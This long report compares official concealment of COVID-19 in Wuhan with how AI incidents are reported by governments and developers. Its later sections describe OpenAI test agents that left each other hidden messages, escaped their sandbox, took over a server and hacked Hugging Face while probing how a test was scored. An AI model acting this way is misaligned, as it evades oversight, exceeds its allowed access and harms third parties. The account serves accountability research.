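Between 26 and 29 December 2019, Zhang Jixian, a respiratory doctor in Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province in central China, saw seven patients with an unexplained pneumonia. Three belonged to one family and four worked at the Huanan Seafood Market. On 27 December she alerted her hospital, which immediately alerted the district's disease control centre. But hospitals in Wuhan reported such cases by telephone instead of entering them in the online system. On 30 December the city's health commission ordered hospitals to email their cases by 4 p.m. and forbade anyone to release information without approval. Gao learned of the outbreak from social media the same day.

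Yanzhong Huang, whose account of SARS made the career explanation well known, writes in *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak* that disease surveillance appeared to work until the end of December 2019. National experts were on their way to Wuhan on 31 December, four days after Zhang's first warning. In 2003, the ministry's experts reached Guangzhou 18 days after the diagnosis in Heyuan. Wuhan officials could no longer hide the outbreak from the central government, but they could still hide its size and how it spread.

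The main obstacle to reporting was the definition of a case, which required a link to the seafood market. If the virus was spreading from person to person, most new patients would never have been near the market, so the rule excluded the patients who could have proved that it was spreading this way. Hospitals also needed permission to report. According to the national centre, Wuhan entered some cases in the online system between 3 and 10 January. On 9 January, however, provincial officials reportedly deleted two that a hospital had submitted. Three days later the province ruled that no case could be entered until city and provincial experts had confirmed it and the provincial health commission had approved it. The system received nothing from 10 to 24 January. Doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital said that an instruction to report cautiously had turned into "trying not to report at all".

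The table, based on Huang's chronology, shows how far apart the different accounts were.

| Date | Known in Wuhan's hospitals or to local officials | Known to national health authorities | What the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | Unexplained pneumonia, including in one family | There was an outbreak | 27 cases, no apparent spread between people |
| 5 January | A new virus about 80 per cent similar to SARS | A SARS-like virus, from a laboratory in Shanghai | 59 cases |
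| 11 January | Hospital staff were catching it | Apparently nothing about the staff | 41 cases, no infected staff |
| 14 January | The virus was spreading in hospitals | Wider spread was likelier, after a case in Thailand | No new cases |
| 20 January | One patient had infected 14 staff at one hospital | The same, from their own experts | The virus spreads between people |

The published total fell from 59 to 41, presumably because the city had stopped counting patients without a positive test. It then stayed at 41 for a week. The city's legislature met from 6 to 10 January and the province's from 11 to 17 January, and the health commission announced no new cases until the morning after the second meeting ended. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that 1,723 people in Wuhan had fallen ill by 12 January. Many of them would not have been in hospital, so concealment explains only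 part of the difference between the estimate and the published total.

The most damaging omission was that hospital staff had fallen ill. Disease control experts later found that seven health workers were sick by 11 January, the day the city's health commission told the public that none were. A second group of national experts, who spent ten days in Wuhan from 8 January, did not hear about these cases either. The group, whose leader caught the virus, concluded that there was no clear evidence of spread between people.

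The news finally reached national leaders from outside Hubei. A hospital in Shenzhen found the virus in a family, including one member who had not been to Wuhan, and on 17 January Yuen Kwok-yung, a Hong Kong microbiologist, emailed the national centre about it. Yuen then joined a third group of experts, led by Zhong Nanshan, who had treated SARS patients in Guangdong. Doctors in Wuhan answered the group's questions from a script, but Zhong kept asking until he learned about the 14 infected staff. Zhong announced the infections on television on 20 January. Three days later the government sealed off Wuhan, but five million people had already left.

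### The dispute over blame

On 27 January 2020 the mayor of Wuhan, Zhou Xianwang, told state television that a local government could release information about the outbreak only after it was authorized to do so. The infectious disease law then in force partly supported him, because it allowed only national and provincial authorities to publish data on an epidemic or issue an early warning. The Emergency Response Law, however, gave local governments a larger role. Zhou's argument also applied only to what the city told the public, and no law required the city to hide from the national experts that doctors were sick.

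Lv and colleagues conclude that China had centralized reporting after SARS without changing what local leaders were rewarded for. The 2007 law had even given them more power to put order and growth first. A large outbreak during the legislative meetings would have threatened order, and travel limits before the New Year holiday would have hurt tourism. On 15 January the head of the National Health Commission, Ma Xiaowei, reportedly suggested restricting mass gatherings. Three days later a model housing estate in Wuhan held its annual banquet for 40,000 families.

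Lv and colleagues infer the motive from these dates and the general rules of evaluation, and they quote no official admitting it. They also consider the rumour that the virus came from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The institute belongs to the central government, so the city had little reason to protect it, and officials covering up a laboratory leak would hardly have closed the market or required contact with it in their definition of a case.

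The central authorities shared the responsibility. On 3 January the National Health Commission ordered laboratories to hand over their virus samples to designated facilities or destroy them. The Party's general secretary, Xi Jinping, later said that he had made requests about the epidemic at a Politburo Standing Committee meeting on 7 January, but the official report of that meeting did not mention the epidemic. Huang infers from leaked information that Xi wanted officials to contain the outbreak without spoiling the holiday mood. On 14 January Ma warned provincial health officials by teleconference that the disease was significantly more likely to spread, but the public had to wait another six days for a warning.

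National leaders also knew enough to have been more cautious. Yang points out that laboratories in Wuhan, Guangzhou and Beijing had sequenced the virus by about the new year. He thinks officials and experts gave too much weight to the theory that people were catching it from animals at the market, which makes the narrow case definition look more like an honest mistake. But Lv and colleagues say the city added the requirement of a link to the market to a protocol that the national experts had written. If they are right, the experts' error can't excuse the narrow definition.

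As with Beijing in 2003, career incentives best explain why the city hid its patient numbers and staff infections from its superiors. The silence toward the public also suited the central government, so career incentives aren't needed to explain it.

In February 2020 the Party dismissed the Party secretaries of Wuhan and Hubei and the two heads of the provincial health commission. No national official lost his post, and Huang takes this as a sign that the local officials were largely responsible. This is weak evidence, because the central leadership had taken part in the failure it was judging. It had dismissed the health minister in 2003, but in 2020 Ma kept his job, even though he had vouched for Beijing's false count as a vice-minister during SARS.

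### Zero-COVID: when cases ended careers

At the start of the pandemic, most local leaders were reluctant to impose lockdowns because their promotions depended on strong economic figures, according to *Career incentives of local leaders and crisis response* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2022). The Party centre then decided to eliminate the virus wherever it appeared, a policy known as zero-COVID that lasted until December 2022. The responsibility pledges of 2003 had made officials answerable for local cases for a few months, but this time the pressure lasted almost three years. Preventing an outbreak now counted for more than growth, according to an article in The Diplomat (2022). The centre could not watch every local government, so it set them all the same target and let local leaders choose the methods.

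In 2021, the Party honoured Zhang Zheng, the Party chief of a district in Lhasa, the capital of Tibet, as one of 103 "outstanding county chiefs". He lost his post in August 2022 after cases rose in the city, according to the South China Morning Post's *Why China's local officials will remain caught in zero-Covid 'paradox'*. Officials who were too strict had less to fear. Another article in The Diplomat reports that strict enforcers were promoted despite public anger. One example it gives is the mayor of Dandong, a city on the North Korean border, who had been forced to apologize for a harsh lockdown.

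*Crisis Control in Top-down Bureaucracy* (Gong, Yan and Zhao, 2023) tested whether ambition made leaders react more strongly, and *Three Essays on Applied Microeconomics and Political Economy* (Yan, 2024) gives the details. The study covers 274 prefectures from April 2021 to December 2022. It compares party secretaries aged 54 to 57, who were close to their last chance of promotion before the cutoff of 58, with all the others, who were either younger or already too old. It counts a prefecture as having zero-COVID measures on a given day if at least one community in it was officially a medium- or high-risk area, which local officials had some freedom to decide.

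On an average day, about 7 per cent of prefectures had such measures. For each additional daily case, averaged over the past week, the chance of having them rose by 0.73 percentage points more under a secretary aged 54 to 57 than under other secretaries. At ten cases a day, the difference was about seven percentage points. When there were no cases, the two groups behaved alike. The difference was clear only in outbreaks of more than 50 cases in total. It was smaller in richer and more urban prefectures, where restrictions cost more, so ambitious leaders evidently still cared about the economy.

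Measures also affect the number of cases, so a secretary who hesitates may end up with a large outbreak and no restrictions, which would exaggerate the contrast with a more ambitious colleague. Yan therefore repeated the analysis using only the days from one week before each outbreak to four weeks after it began, when case numbers depended more on luck. The effect was larger, at 1.25 points per case. But when he followed the two groups day by day after the first case, the gap was not statistically significant.

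The study also relies on official case counts. If ambitious secretaries understated their cases, their response to each case would look stronger than it was. Small outbreaks may have gone unreported, but mass testing made larger ones hard to hide, and any that were hidden would soon have been discovered as the virus spread. The study is therefore good evidence that career prospects affected what leaders did about known cases, but not strong evidence about whether they reported them.

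Some researchers think the pressure did more good than harm. *The impact of accountability on local officials’ behavior* argues that the threat of punishment made officials work harder at controlling the pandemic. However, Yan estimates that zero-COVID reduced China's GDP by 3.9 per cent in 2022.

### The missing deaths of December 2022

When the government abandoned zero-COVID in December 2022, the virus spread faster than anyone could test for it. Over the next month the authorities reported only a few dozen deaths. Health officials said on 20 December that they counted a death only if the virus had caused pneumonia or respiratory failure, so they usually left out patients with heart disease who died after catching the virus.

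On 14 January 2023 the National Health Commission announced 59,938 deaths in hospitals since 8 December. Respiratory failure caused 5,503 of them, and the remaining 54,435 patients had died of other illnesses combined with the infection. The narrow definition therefore explains most of the missing deaths but not all, because the earlier figures also omitted thousands of deaths that met it. The new total still excluded people who died at home.

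Local officials' ambition does not explain the undercount well. The national authorities chose the definition, and mayors no longer risked losing their posts over cases in their cities. Overwhelmed hospitals probably caused some of the undercount. The national leadership also had its own motive, since it had presented China's low death toll for three years as proof that its policy was right. It is unknown how many deaths, if any, local officials removed from the figures.

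### The health laws of 2025

In February 2020 Xi called the epidemic a major test of the country's system of government, but he described the failures as weak links and loopholes to be repaired. Yang argues that this drew attention away from the incentives of officials. The repairs were also slow. The National Health Commission published a draft of a new infectious disease law in October 2020, but the legislature did not begin debating it until three years later. Officials were busy with zero-COVID, and Yang adds that the leadership was celebrating its success and was in no hurry to examine its early mistakes.

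China opened the National Disease Control and Prevention Administration in 2021 to give disease control more authority. It ranks half a level below a ministry and answers to the National Health Commission. Its local branches took longer, and Hubei's did not open until May 2023.

The legislature finally adopted the revised disease law on 30 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 September. A second law, on public health emergencies, was adopted on 12 September and took effect in November. *April 2025* (Changhao, 2025), an issue of a newsletter on China's legislature, explains the reporting rules in the first law, and *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (China Daily, 2025) describes those in the second. Several of these rules correspond closely to the failures in Wuhan.

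| What happened in Wuhan | What the laws of 2025 provide |
|---|---|
| Hospitals telephoned or emailed their reports | Hospitals must report unexplained outbreaks online within two hours |
| City and province decided which cases could go in | Nobody may interfere with reporting, and local governments and hospitals face penalties if they do |
| The mayor said he lacked authority to inform the public | County and city governments may issue warnings and must publish data |
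| Police reprimanded doctors who warned others | People who report in good time are exempt from liability, even if they turn out to be wrong |
| News passed through city and province | A county must inform the level above and may also go directly to a higher one |

The revised law also promises rewards to people who promptly report a new disease, according to Xinhua's *China revises law to strengthen infectious disease prevention, control* (2025). In February 2026 the disease control administration set out a reward scheme for the first people and institutions to report a major outbreak. It had also told provinces to take reports from the public through telephone hotlines and the messaging app WeChat. Rules issued at the end of 2025 require officials to watch signals such as fever clinic visits and online medicine sales. These channels can alert officials even if a hospital director is afraid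 to report, but someone still has to judge what a rise in cough medicine sales means.

Protection for mistaken reports matters because the first report of a new disease is nearly always uncertain, and a doctor who could be punished for being wrong will wait for more tests. But the protection covers reports made through lawful channels. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, sent his warning to former classmates, and police made him sign a statement that he had spread falsehoods. A doctor who warned former classmates today might well not be protected.

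The exemption also covers only legal liability, so it does not protect an official from being passed over for promotion. In terms of the earlier formula, the laws raise the penalty for concealment, K, and the new channels raise the chance of exposure, p. The career damage from reporting, C, remains for a mayor whose superiors would rather not hear about an outbreak during a political meeting. He is allowed to report past them, but few mayors are likely to inform on the people who decide their next job.

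The army remains partly outside these rules. Under Article 8 of the revised disease law, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on the Prevention and Treatment* (2025), both the law and the military's own regulations apply to the armed forces, and the military's health department is responsible for supervision. Changhao notes that central civilian and military agencies must now share information during an epidemic. This requirement would have helped in Beijing in 2003 if the army had complied with it.

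In April 2026, Yang said that China would probably handle the next new disease better than it had handled COVID-19. He expected the largest improvement to come after the first days, because reporting early would still be politically risky for local officials while nobody knew how serious the disease was.

### What officials are judged on under Xi Jinping

Local leaders are judged less on growth than they were in 2003. Yan writes that the Party's 2014 guidelines reduced the weight of GDP in evaluations and increased the weight of environmental protection, political loyalty and government debt. In a presentation on promotion targets, Gong, Yan and Zhang (2022) list the control of COVID-19 as a further target from 2020.

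A mayor judged less on growth has less reason to hide an outbreak for fear of deterring investors. The emphasis on loyalty could encourage him either to tell his superiors the truth or to spare them bad news before a holiday, and in January 2020 the signals from above encouraged the latter. New vetoes, such as the one on workplace accidents, also add to the events an official would want to keep off his record.

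Zero-COVID showed how quickly the evaluation of local officials can change once the centre decides that something matters. Leaders who hesitated to cancel a banquet in January 2020 would have risked their posts by holding one two years later. But the centre can only demand results on a danger it already knows about, so in the first days of a new disease mayors are still judged on their other targets.

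## Reporting of AI incidents within governments

Chinese mayors who learn of a dangerous AI failure in December 2026 have clearer instructions than Heyuan's leaders had for pneumonia in December 2002. Nobody seems to have studied whether mayors would follow them, or whether officials in any country report such failures to their superiors. The evidence consists of written rules, a few incidents that reached the press, and how officials have handled other bad news.

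### What Chinese officials are asked to achieve with AI

In August 2025 the State Council launched AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through almost every industry and part of society by 2035. *Opinions of the State Council* (2025), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is addressed to every provincial government and ministry. According to the South China Morning Post, the programme aims for AI-powered devices to reach an adoption rate of over 70 per cent by 2027 and over 90 per cent by 2030. Eighteen provinces have since added detail in their own five-year plans. Ningxia, for example, wants to build more than 80 high-quality datasets, including some for its wine industry.

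Superiors could easily turn an adoption rate or a number of datasets into a hard target. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that local governments short of money are joining the programme too. The number of robots deployed includes any that work badly, and MERICS argues that output per worker would be a better measure of success.

These are goals for the country and its provinces, and a mayor's evaluation may depend on other things. It is unclear how many points AI adoption carries in any city or county, or whether AI safety carries any. If AI follows the pattern of earlier campaigns, adoption will count for more than safety because it is easier to measure. An AI incident would then threaten a mayor much as pneumonia did in 2002, by slowing something he is scored on. Unlike the virus, the failed AI system may also be something he championed.

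Some signals from the centre point the other way. In the week the programme appeared, an official of the national planning agency warned against "disorderly competition and blind expansion", though the official was apparently worried about wasted investment, not accidents. In February 2026 the Party began a five-month campaign to teach local leaders a "correct" understanding of achievement in office. Analysts cited by Frank Chen, a journalist in Shanghai, think the campaign may mean less emphasis on headline growth. A mayor under less pressure for growth can more easily switch off a faulty system, unless AI adoption becomes the new target.

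The national emergency plan, which the State Council revised in early 2025, mentions AI among the dangers it covers, but this alone doesn't give a local leader a reason to report an incident in his city. If the Party made AI incidents a veto target, he would have a strong reason to hide them.

### One hour, two hours or four

China's firmest reporting duty is in its cybersecurity rules. Since 1 November 2025, the *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* have required anyone who owns or runs a network to report serious incidents within hours (English version from China Law Library). They apparently also apply to a city government with its own network.

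| Who has the incident | Who must hear first | Deadline | Next step for the worst incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure | The responsible cybersecurity agency and the police | 1 hour | National authorities within half an hour |
| Central government bodies | Their own cyberspace office | 2 hours | National cyberspace agency within an hour |
| Everyone else | Provincial cyberspace agency | 4 hours | National cyberspace agency within an hour |

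Operators must send the basic facts on time even if they don't yet know the cause. They must add the rest within 24 hours and submit a full account within 30 days of the end of the incident. Their contracts with maintenance firms must also require the firms to tell them about incidents. Anyone can call a hotline.

The rules affect all three quantities in the earlier formula. If a late, incomplete or false report leads to significant harm, the organization and the people responsible face heavier penalties, which raises K. Those who report properly and act to limit the damage may get a reduced penalty or none, which lowers C. The hotline and the contractors raise p. Agencies that receive reports can also be held accountable for not passing them on. These rules are better designed than the order of April 2003, which threatened officials who hid SARS cases but apparently offered nothing to those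 who admitted it.

But operators grade their own incidents against official guidelines, and only those graded as serious have to be reported. An official who grades a serious failure as minor is in much the same position as a hospital that left a SARS patient in the "suspected" category. The heavier penalties apply only if significant harm follows, so he may take the risk that it won't. The leniency also applies only to penalties and doesn't protect his chances of promotion.

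Most reports from outside the central government pass through a provincial agency. If provincial leaders control the agency's staff and budget, as they did those of the health bureaus in 2003, the agency may hesitate to send the capital bad news about their projects. Separate rules apply to incidents that involve state secrets.

The rules don't mention AI. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), an incident is an event that harms networks, information systems, or the data and applications in them, including through defective software. If an AI agent deleted a city's land records, that would probably qualify. Bad advice given to hundreds of patients by a diagnostic system that was running normally might not, because it wouldn't have damaged any network or data. An official with such a system could argue, as the head of Guangdong's health department did in 2003, that the law did not require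 him to tell anyone.

### American agencies and their AI officers

Senior American officials have made it clear that they want AI adopted quickly, although their subordinates have no township-style contracts that list AI targets. For civilian agencies, the main rules are in a memo from Russell Vought, the director of the White House's budget office (OMB). The memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought 2025), requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it, monitor it afterwards and stop using it if it doesn't meet minimum standards. AI is high-impact if its output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency that exempts a system from a requirement must tell OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. However, the memo has no general requirement that agencies tell OMB or anyone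 else outside the agency when a system fails.

News of a failure may therefore get no further than the agency's chief AI officer. That officer is supposed to promote AI as well as oversee its risks, and can also grant the exemptions. The memo encourages agencies to let the official responsible for a programme's results accept the risks of its AI. Both officials have a reason to treat a failure as a temporary problem with a new system. Someone who did not help develop the system must review its impact assessment, but the reviewer works for the same agency.

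Military and intelligence systems are largely outside these rules. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced the previous administration's policy for them, which President Trump blamed for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" but does not itself require anyone to report an incident. The definition covers malfunctions, attacks and lost data. It is debatable whether it covers a chatbot that invents a fact, since chatbots sometimes do that when working normally. Trump also ordered a classified annex and, within 90 days, a governance policy with reporting requirements, so military officials may have duties that the public cannot see.

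### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). American forces prepared to intercept the ship. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that they called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's sources said the intelligence report was "entirely false" but "almost started a war". According to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, aircraft were already in the air when a senior analyst reread the report.

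CNN relied on four anonymous sources, and neither government confirmed the story when it appeared. If it is accurate, the military's internal checks worked, though very late. Officials had strong reason to pass the correction up quickly, since boarding the ship would have been far worse for them than cancelling the operation. Once the danger was over, they had much less reason to tell anyone else, because the near miss had done no visible damage and disclosing it would have embarrassed the command that produced the report. CNN published the story on 18 September, at least three months after the event.

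Within days, three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to the facts, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026). They also raised a strike on Minab, in Iran, for which an AI targeting system had reportedly used outdated geographical data, and asked whether there had been other serious undisclosed failures. Each is the senior Democrat on a committee or subcommittee that oversees intelligence, the armed forces or military spending. Their letter relied on press reports, so perhaps nobody had told them about either event, though they may have had secret briefings they could not mention.

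Inspectors general work inside federal agencies but report to both Congress and the agency's head. They are the bypass channel best suited to secret programmes, because they can read classified files. But the president can remove them, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed more than a dozen at once, including the Pentagon's. The senators belonged to the minority party, so they could ask for an investigation but not force one.

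Congress also has its own auditor, the Government Accountability Office. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the agencies it examined did not regularly collect and share what they had learned from buying AI. Those lessons concern things like costs and contractors' proposals, which are much less embarrassing than an accident, so these agencies are unlikely to be better at sharing their failures.

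### Four years of false debts in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is one of the best-documented cases of officials keeping quiet about a faulty automated system. It used simple arithmetic, not AI. The system took a welfare recipient's yearly income from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earned 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The calculation spread her yearly income of 26,000 dollars evenly, at 1,000 dollars a fortnight, including the fortnights in which she had earned nothing. She then appeared to have hidden income while claiming benefits, and she had to prove otherwise. The government unlawfully claimed at least 1.7 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people.

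Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that this kind of averaging did not comply with the law. A royal commission found in 2023 that the proposal sent to the cabinet in 2015 left the warning out. It also found that a department head had stayed silent, knowing that her minister wanted to pursue the scheme and that the promised savings depended on averaging. Officials later misled the ombudsman investigating complaints about the scheme.

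Australia had all the bypass channels that China lacked in 2003. Newspapers were covering the false debts by early 2017, and the Senate held an inquiry that year, but the government did not concede in court that such a debt was unlawful until November 2019. Outsiders could see the harm but not the legal advice. The people who left out the warning apparently did so to please a minister, even though they had no performance contract or one-vote veto to fear.

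Later rules did not fully close this gap. An Australian policy of September 2024 required agencies to name an official accountable for their use of AI and to notify the government's digital agency of new high-risk uses. As with the American rule on exemptions, the centre learns where agencies use risky AI, but not when it goes wrong.

### The incident channel between the United States and China

After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what the two sides would tell each other. The governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls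 AI "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage defines an incident. Huxiu describes the channel as still only a concept. It reports that China had not clearly said who would answer on its side, and that the two countries had not agreed on who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security.

Huxiu attributes the agreement to the ship, because CNN's story appeared two days before the negotiators met. Neither government has linked the two, and two days is very little time to create a diplomatic channel. But if Huxiu is right, anonymous sources contributed more to the agreement than any official report did.

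A government can tell other governments only what its own lower levels have told it. If a channel like this had existed for diseases on 3 April 2003, China would presumably have used it to report the health minister's false count of 12 SARS cases in Beijing, and China's leaders may well have believed that number.

The channel can do little about this. In the earlier example of four handovers, about 41 per cent of the bad news reached the national leaders. If they share half of what they hear, the other country learns of about 20 per cent. Even if diplomats persuaded them to share everything, the figure would rise only to about 41 per cent. To raise it further, the leaders would have to change how their officials report to them.

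The American side has the same problem. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, led the talks on the channel, and news of a mistake by an analyst in a special operations command would have to pass through many people to reach him. A government that hears nothing can't tell whether the other side is hiding an incident or doesn't know about it, and in a crisis it might wrongly conclude that the other side is lying.

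### How an AI incident differs from an outbreak

SARS was hard to keep from outsiders for long because people emptied pharmacies, hospital wards filled and patients carried the disease to other countries. Some AI incidents are just as visible. Huxiu cites Stanford University's count of 362 AI incidents in 2025, 55 per cent more than the year before, and a British institute's count of 1,664 cases of AI systems out of control by August 2026. But such counts can include only what outsiders noticed or insiders disclosed. Without CNN's sources, the false report about the ship would presumably not have been in either count.

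A hidden outbreak also keeps growing, so it becomes harder to hide every week. An AI failure may do all its damage at once. If many offices use the same system, an error can affect all of them on the same day, before even a report due within four hours reaches the province. Or the danger may pass, as it did with the ship, and nothing afterwards exposes it. Such a near miss is as easy to hide as a small outbreak that dies out on its own. Some failures do last, as Robodebt did, but the people affected may not realize for years that their problems have a common cause.

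The largest difference between SARS and an AI incident within a government is who holds the evidence. In 2003, doctors in many hospitals could see the patients, laboratories in several countries could examine the virus, and a retired surgeon could ask his former colleagues how many patients they had. The evidence of an AI failure is mostly in records of what a user typed, which version of the system answered and what it produced. The agency or its supplier holds these records, and the supplier may have its own reasons to keep quiet. An outsider has no similar way to find out what a chatbot told an intelligence analyst.

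Such records could also make it harder for officials to hide a failure by leaving it out of a report, if computers automatically sent copies to an inspector general. Unlike China's online disease system, this would not depend on someone entering each case. But somebody would still have to notice the failure in the records, and the false answer that the analyst's chatbot gave about the ship's cargo probably looked much like its other answers.

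## Reporting of AI incidents by developers

Developers, the companies that build advanced AI models, usually see a model fail before any government does, because they test and use new models internally before selling them. For a regulator to learn of the failure, an employee must tell the company's leaders, and the leaders must tell the regulator. If bad news gets through each of these steps 80 per cent of the time, as in the earlier example of China's five levels, the regulator hears 64 per cent of it. Nobody has measured the real figure for any developer. The evidence consists of what employees and companies stand to lose, a few incidents that became public, and measurements from other industries.

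### What employees and companies stand to lose

An engineer who reports that a new model has misbehaved may delay a release that hundreds of colleagues are working towards. If she is wrong, she has wasted the company's time. If she says nothing and the problem goes away, nobody will ask her about it. But reporting often doesn't require her to admit a mistake, because she only noticed the misbehaviour. Developers also employ safety teams to find such problems, whereas no county in China had a similar team for pneumonia in 2002.

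Many employees also own shares in their company. In October 2025 current and former staff of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sold about 6.6 billion dollars' worth. Suppose an engineer plans to sell shares worth 2 million dollars and expects that news of an incident would lower their price by 5 per cent before the sale. Publicity would cost her 100,000 dollars even if nobody blamed her. Telling her manager doesn't move the share price, so her shares give her a reason to keep the incident from the press and the regulator, but not from her own leaders.

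The leaders have more to lose from publicity. A rival may release its model first, investors may pay less, customers may leave, and injured parties may sue. Knowing about a problem can also have legal consequences. California's reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, and a company that knew of a danger is in a worse position in court than one that did not. A leader who worries about this may prefer not to ask many questions.

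Some of the same interests favour disclosure. A developer that sells its models as safe would look careless and dishonest if an outsider exposed an incident it had hidden. Concealing a serious incident during a share sale could also defraud the buyers. A company that discloses an incident first can at least give its own account of it.

### Eight weeks at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out tasks on their own, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could hack. The test environment should have had no connection to the internet. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August and, for 16 July, from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

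| Date | Who knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team inside OpenAI | Saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Found that agents had taken over an internal server, shut it down and told the maker of its software about the flaw |
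| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced a break-in by an unknown attacker |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer | Asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 20 July | Both companies | Compared evidence and realized that OpenAI's agents were probably the attacker |
| 21 July | The public | Learned this from OpenAI |

OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it had the evidence, and told the public a day later. Tom's Hardware counted ten days between the hack and OpenAI's admission, but OpenAI says that for most of that time it did not know its agents were responsible.

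The news spread much more slowly inside the company. Fifty-five days passed between the first sighting and the call to Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered in early July. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and the break-in began four days later.

It is unclear why the warnings went no further. OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, so no team was clearly responsible for handling it. Doctors in Guangdong faced a similar problem in January 2003, when the disease they were treating had no name. On-call staff also had an incentive to let tests run, because anyone who halts one has to justify the lost work. OpenAI does not say how staff weighed this, and nobody has published interviews with them. The company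 also has an interest in showing that its leaders did not know.

OpenAI has since begun writing rules on which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate, whom they must tell, and who may stop a test. It is also building a system that ends a test automatically if the staff on call don't answer an alert quickly. Such rules help a nervous employee because she no longer has to decide whether a problem is worth her manager's time.

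### An outside investigation on the company's terms

OpenAI's prompt disclosure is weak evidence of what it would have done if Hugging Face had not noticed the attack. By 20 July, Hugging Face had announced the attack and, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, had reported it to law enforcement. The chance of exposure, p in the earlier formula, was therefore close to 1.

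OpenAI may not have disclosed an earlier incident. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, Reuters tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed case in May in which agents hijacked a German website. If Reuters is right, the public learned of it months later, from journalists. OpenAI had written on 28 July that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in, and had mentioned, without details, a few accounts that its models had entered during other tests. Both statements could be true without covering the German website.

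OpenAI's first announcement of the July break-in was also incomplete (OpenAI, 2026). It named the victim and one of the models but did not mention the message board, the number of agents or the warnings of May and June. The company called the findings preliminary, and it may not yet have connected them. Other AI executives publicly demanded more information, and on 23 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI described some of the earlier activity at a security conference in early August and published its full report on 26 August.

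That same day, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that the models were trying to get the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored.

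OpenAI set the terms of the investigation, which limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July and so left out May. They also agreed not to examine how the company had investigated the incident or planned to prevent another. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the scope and terms of the work. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

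METR acknowledges in a footnote that it needs good relations with developers and did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some judgement calls in the drafting and editing. China's local monitoring offices had a similar difficulty with the governments they watched, though METR could at least say so in public. But the investigators had agreed not to examine who at OpenAI knew what, and when.

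### Why California did not require a report

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so the main American reporting duties come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the European Union, the AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how.

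| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or dangerous deception of the developer | The same | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, violations of fundamental rights, or disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
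| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, 5 for a cybersecurity breach |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff responsible for critical safety risks | No section of its own, but general labour law applies | The EU's whistleblower directive applies |

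Nobody died or was injured at Hugging Face, so only California's deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, break it into three conditions. The model must have used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, it must have done so outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and the incident must show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They consider the first two arguable and the third the hardest to meet.

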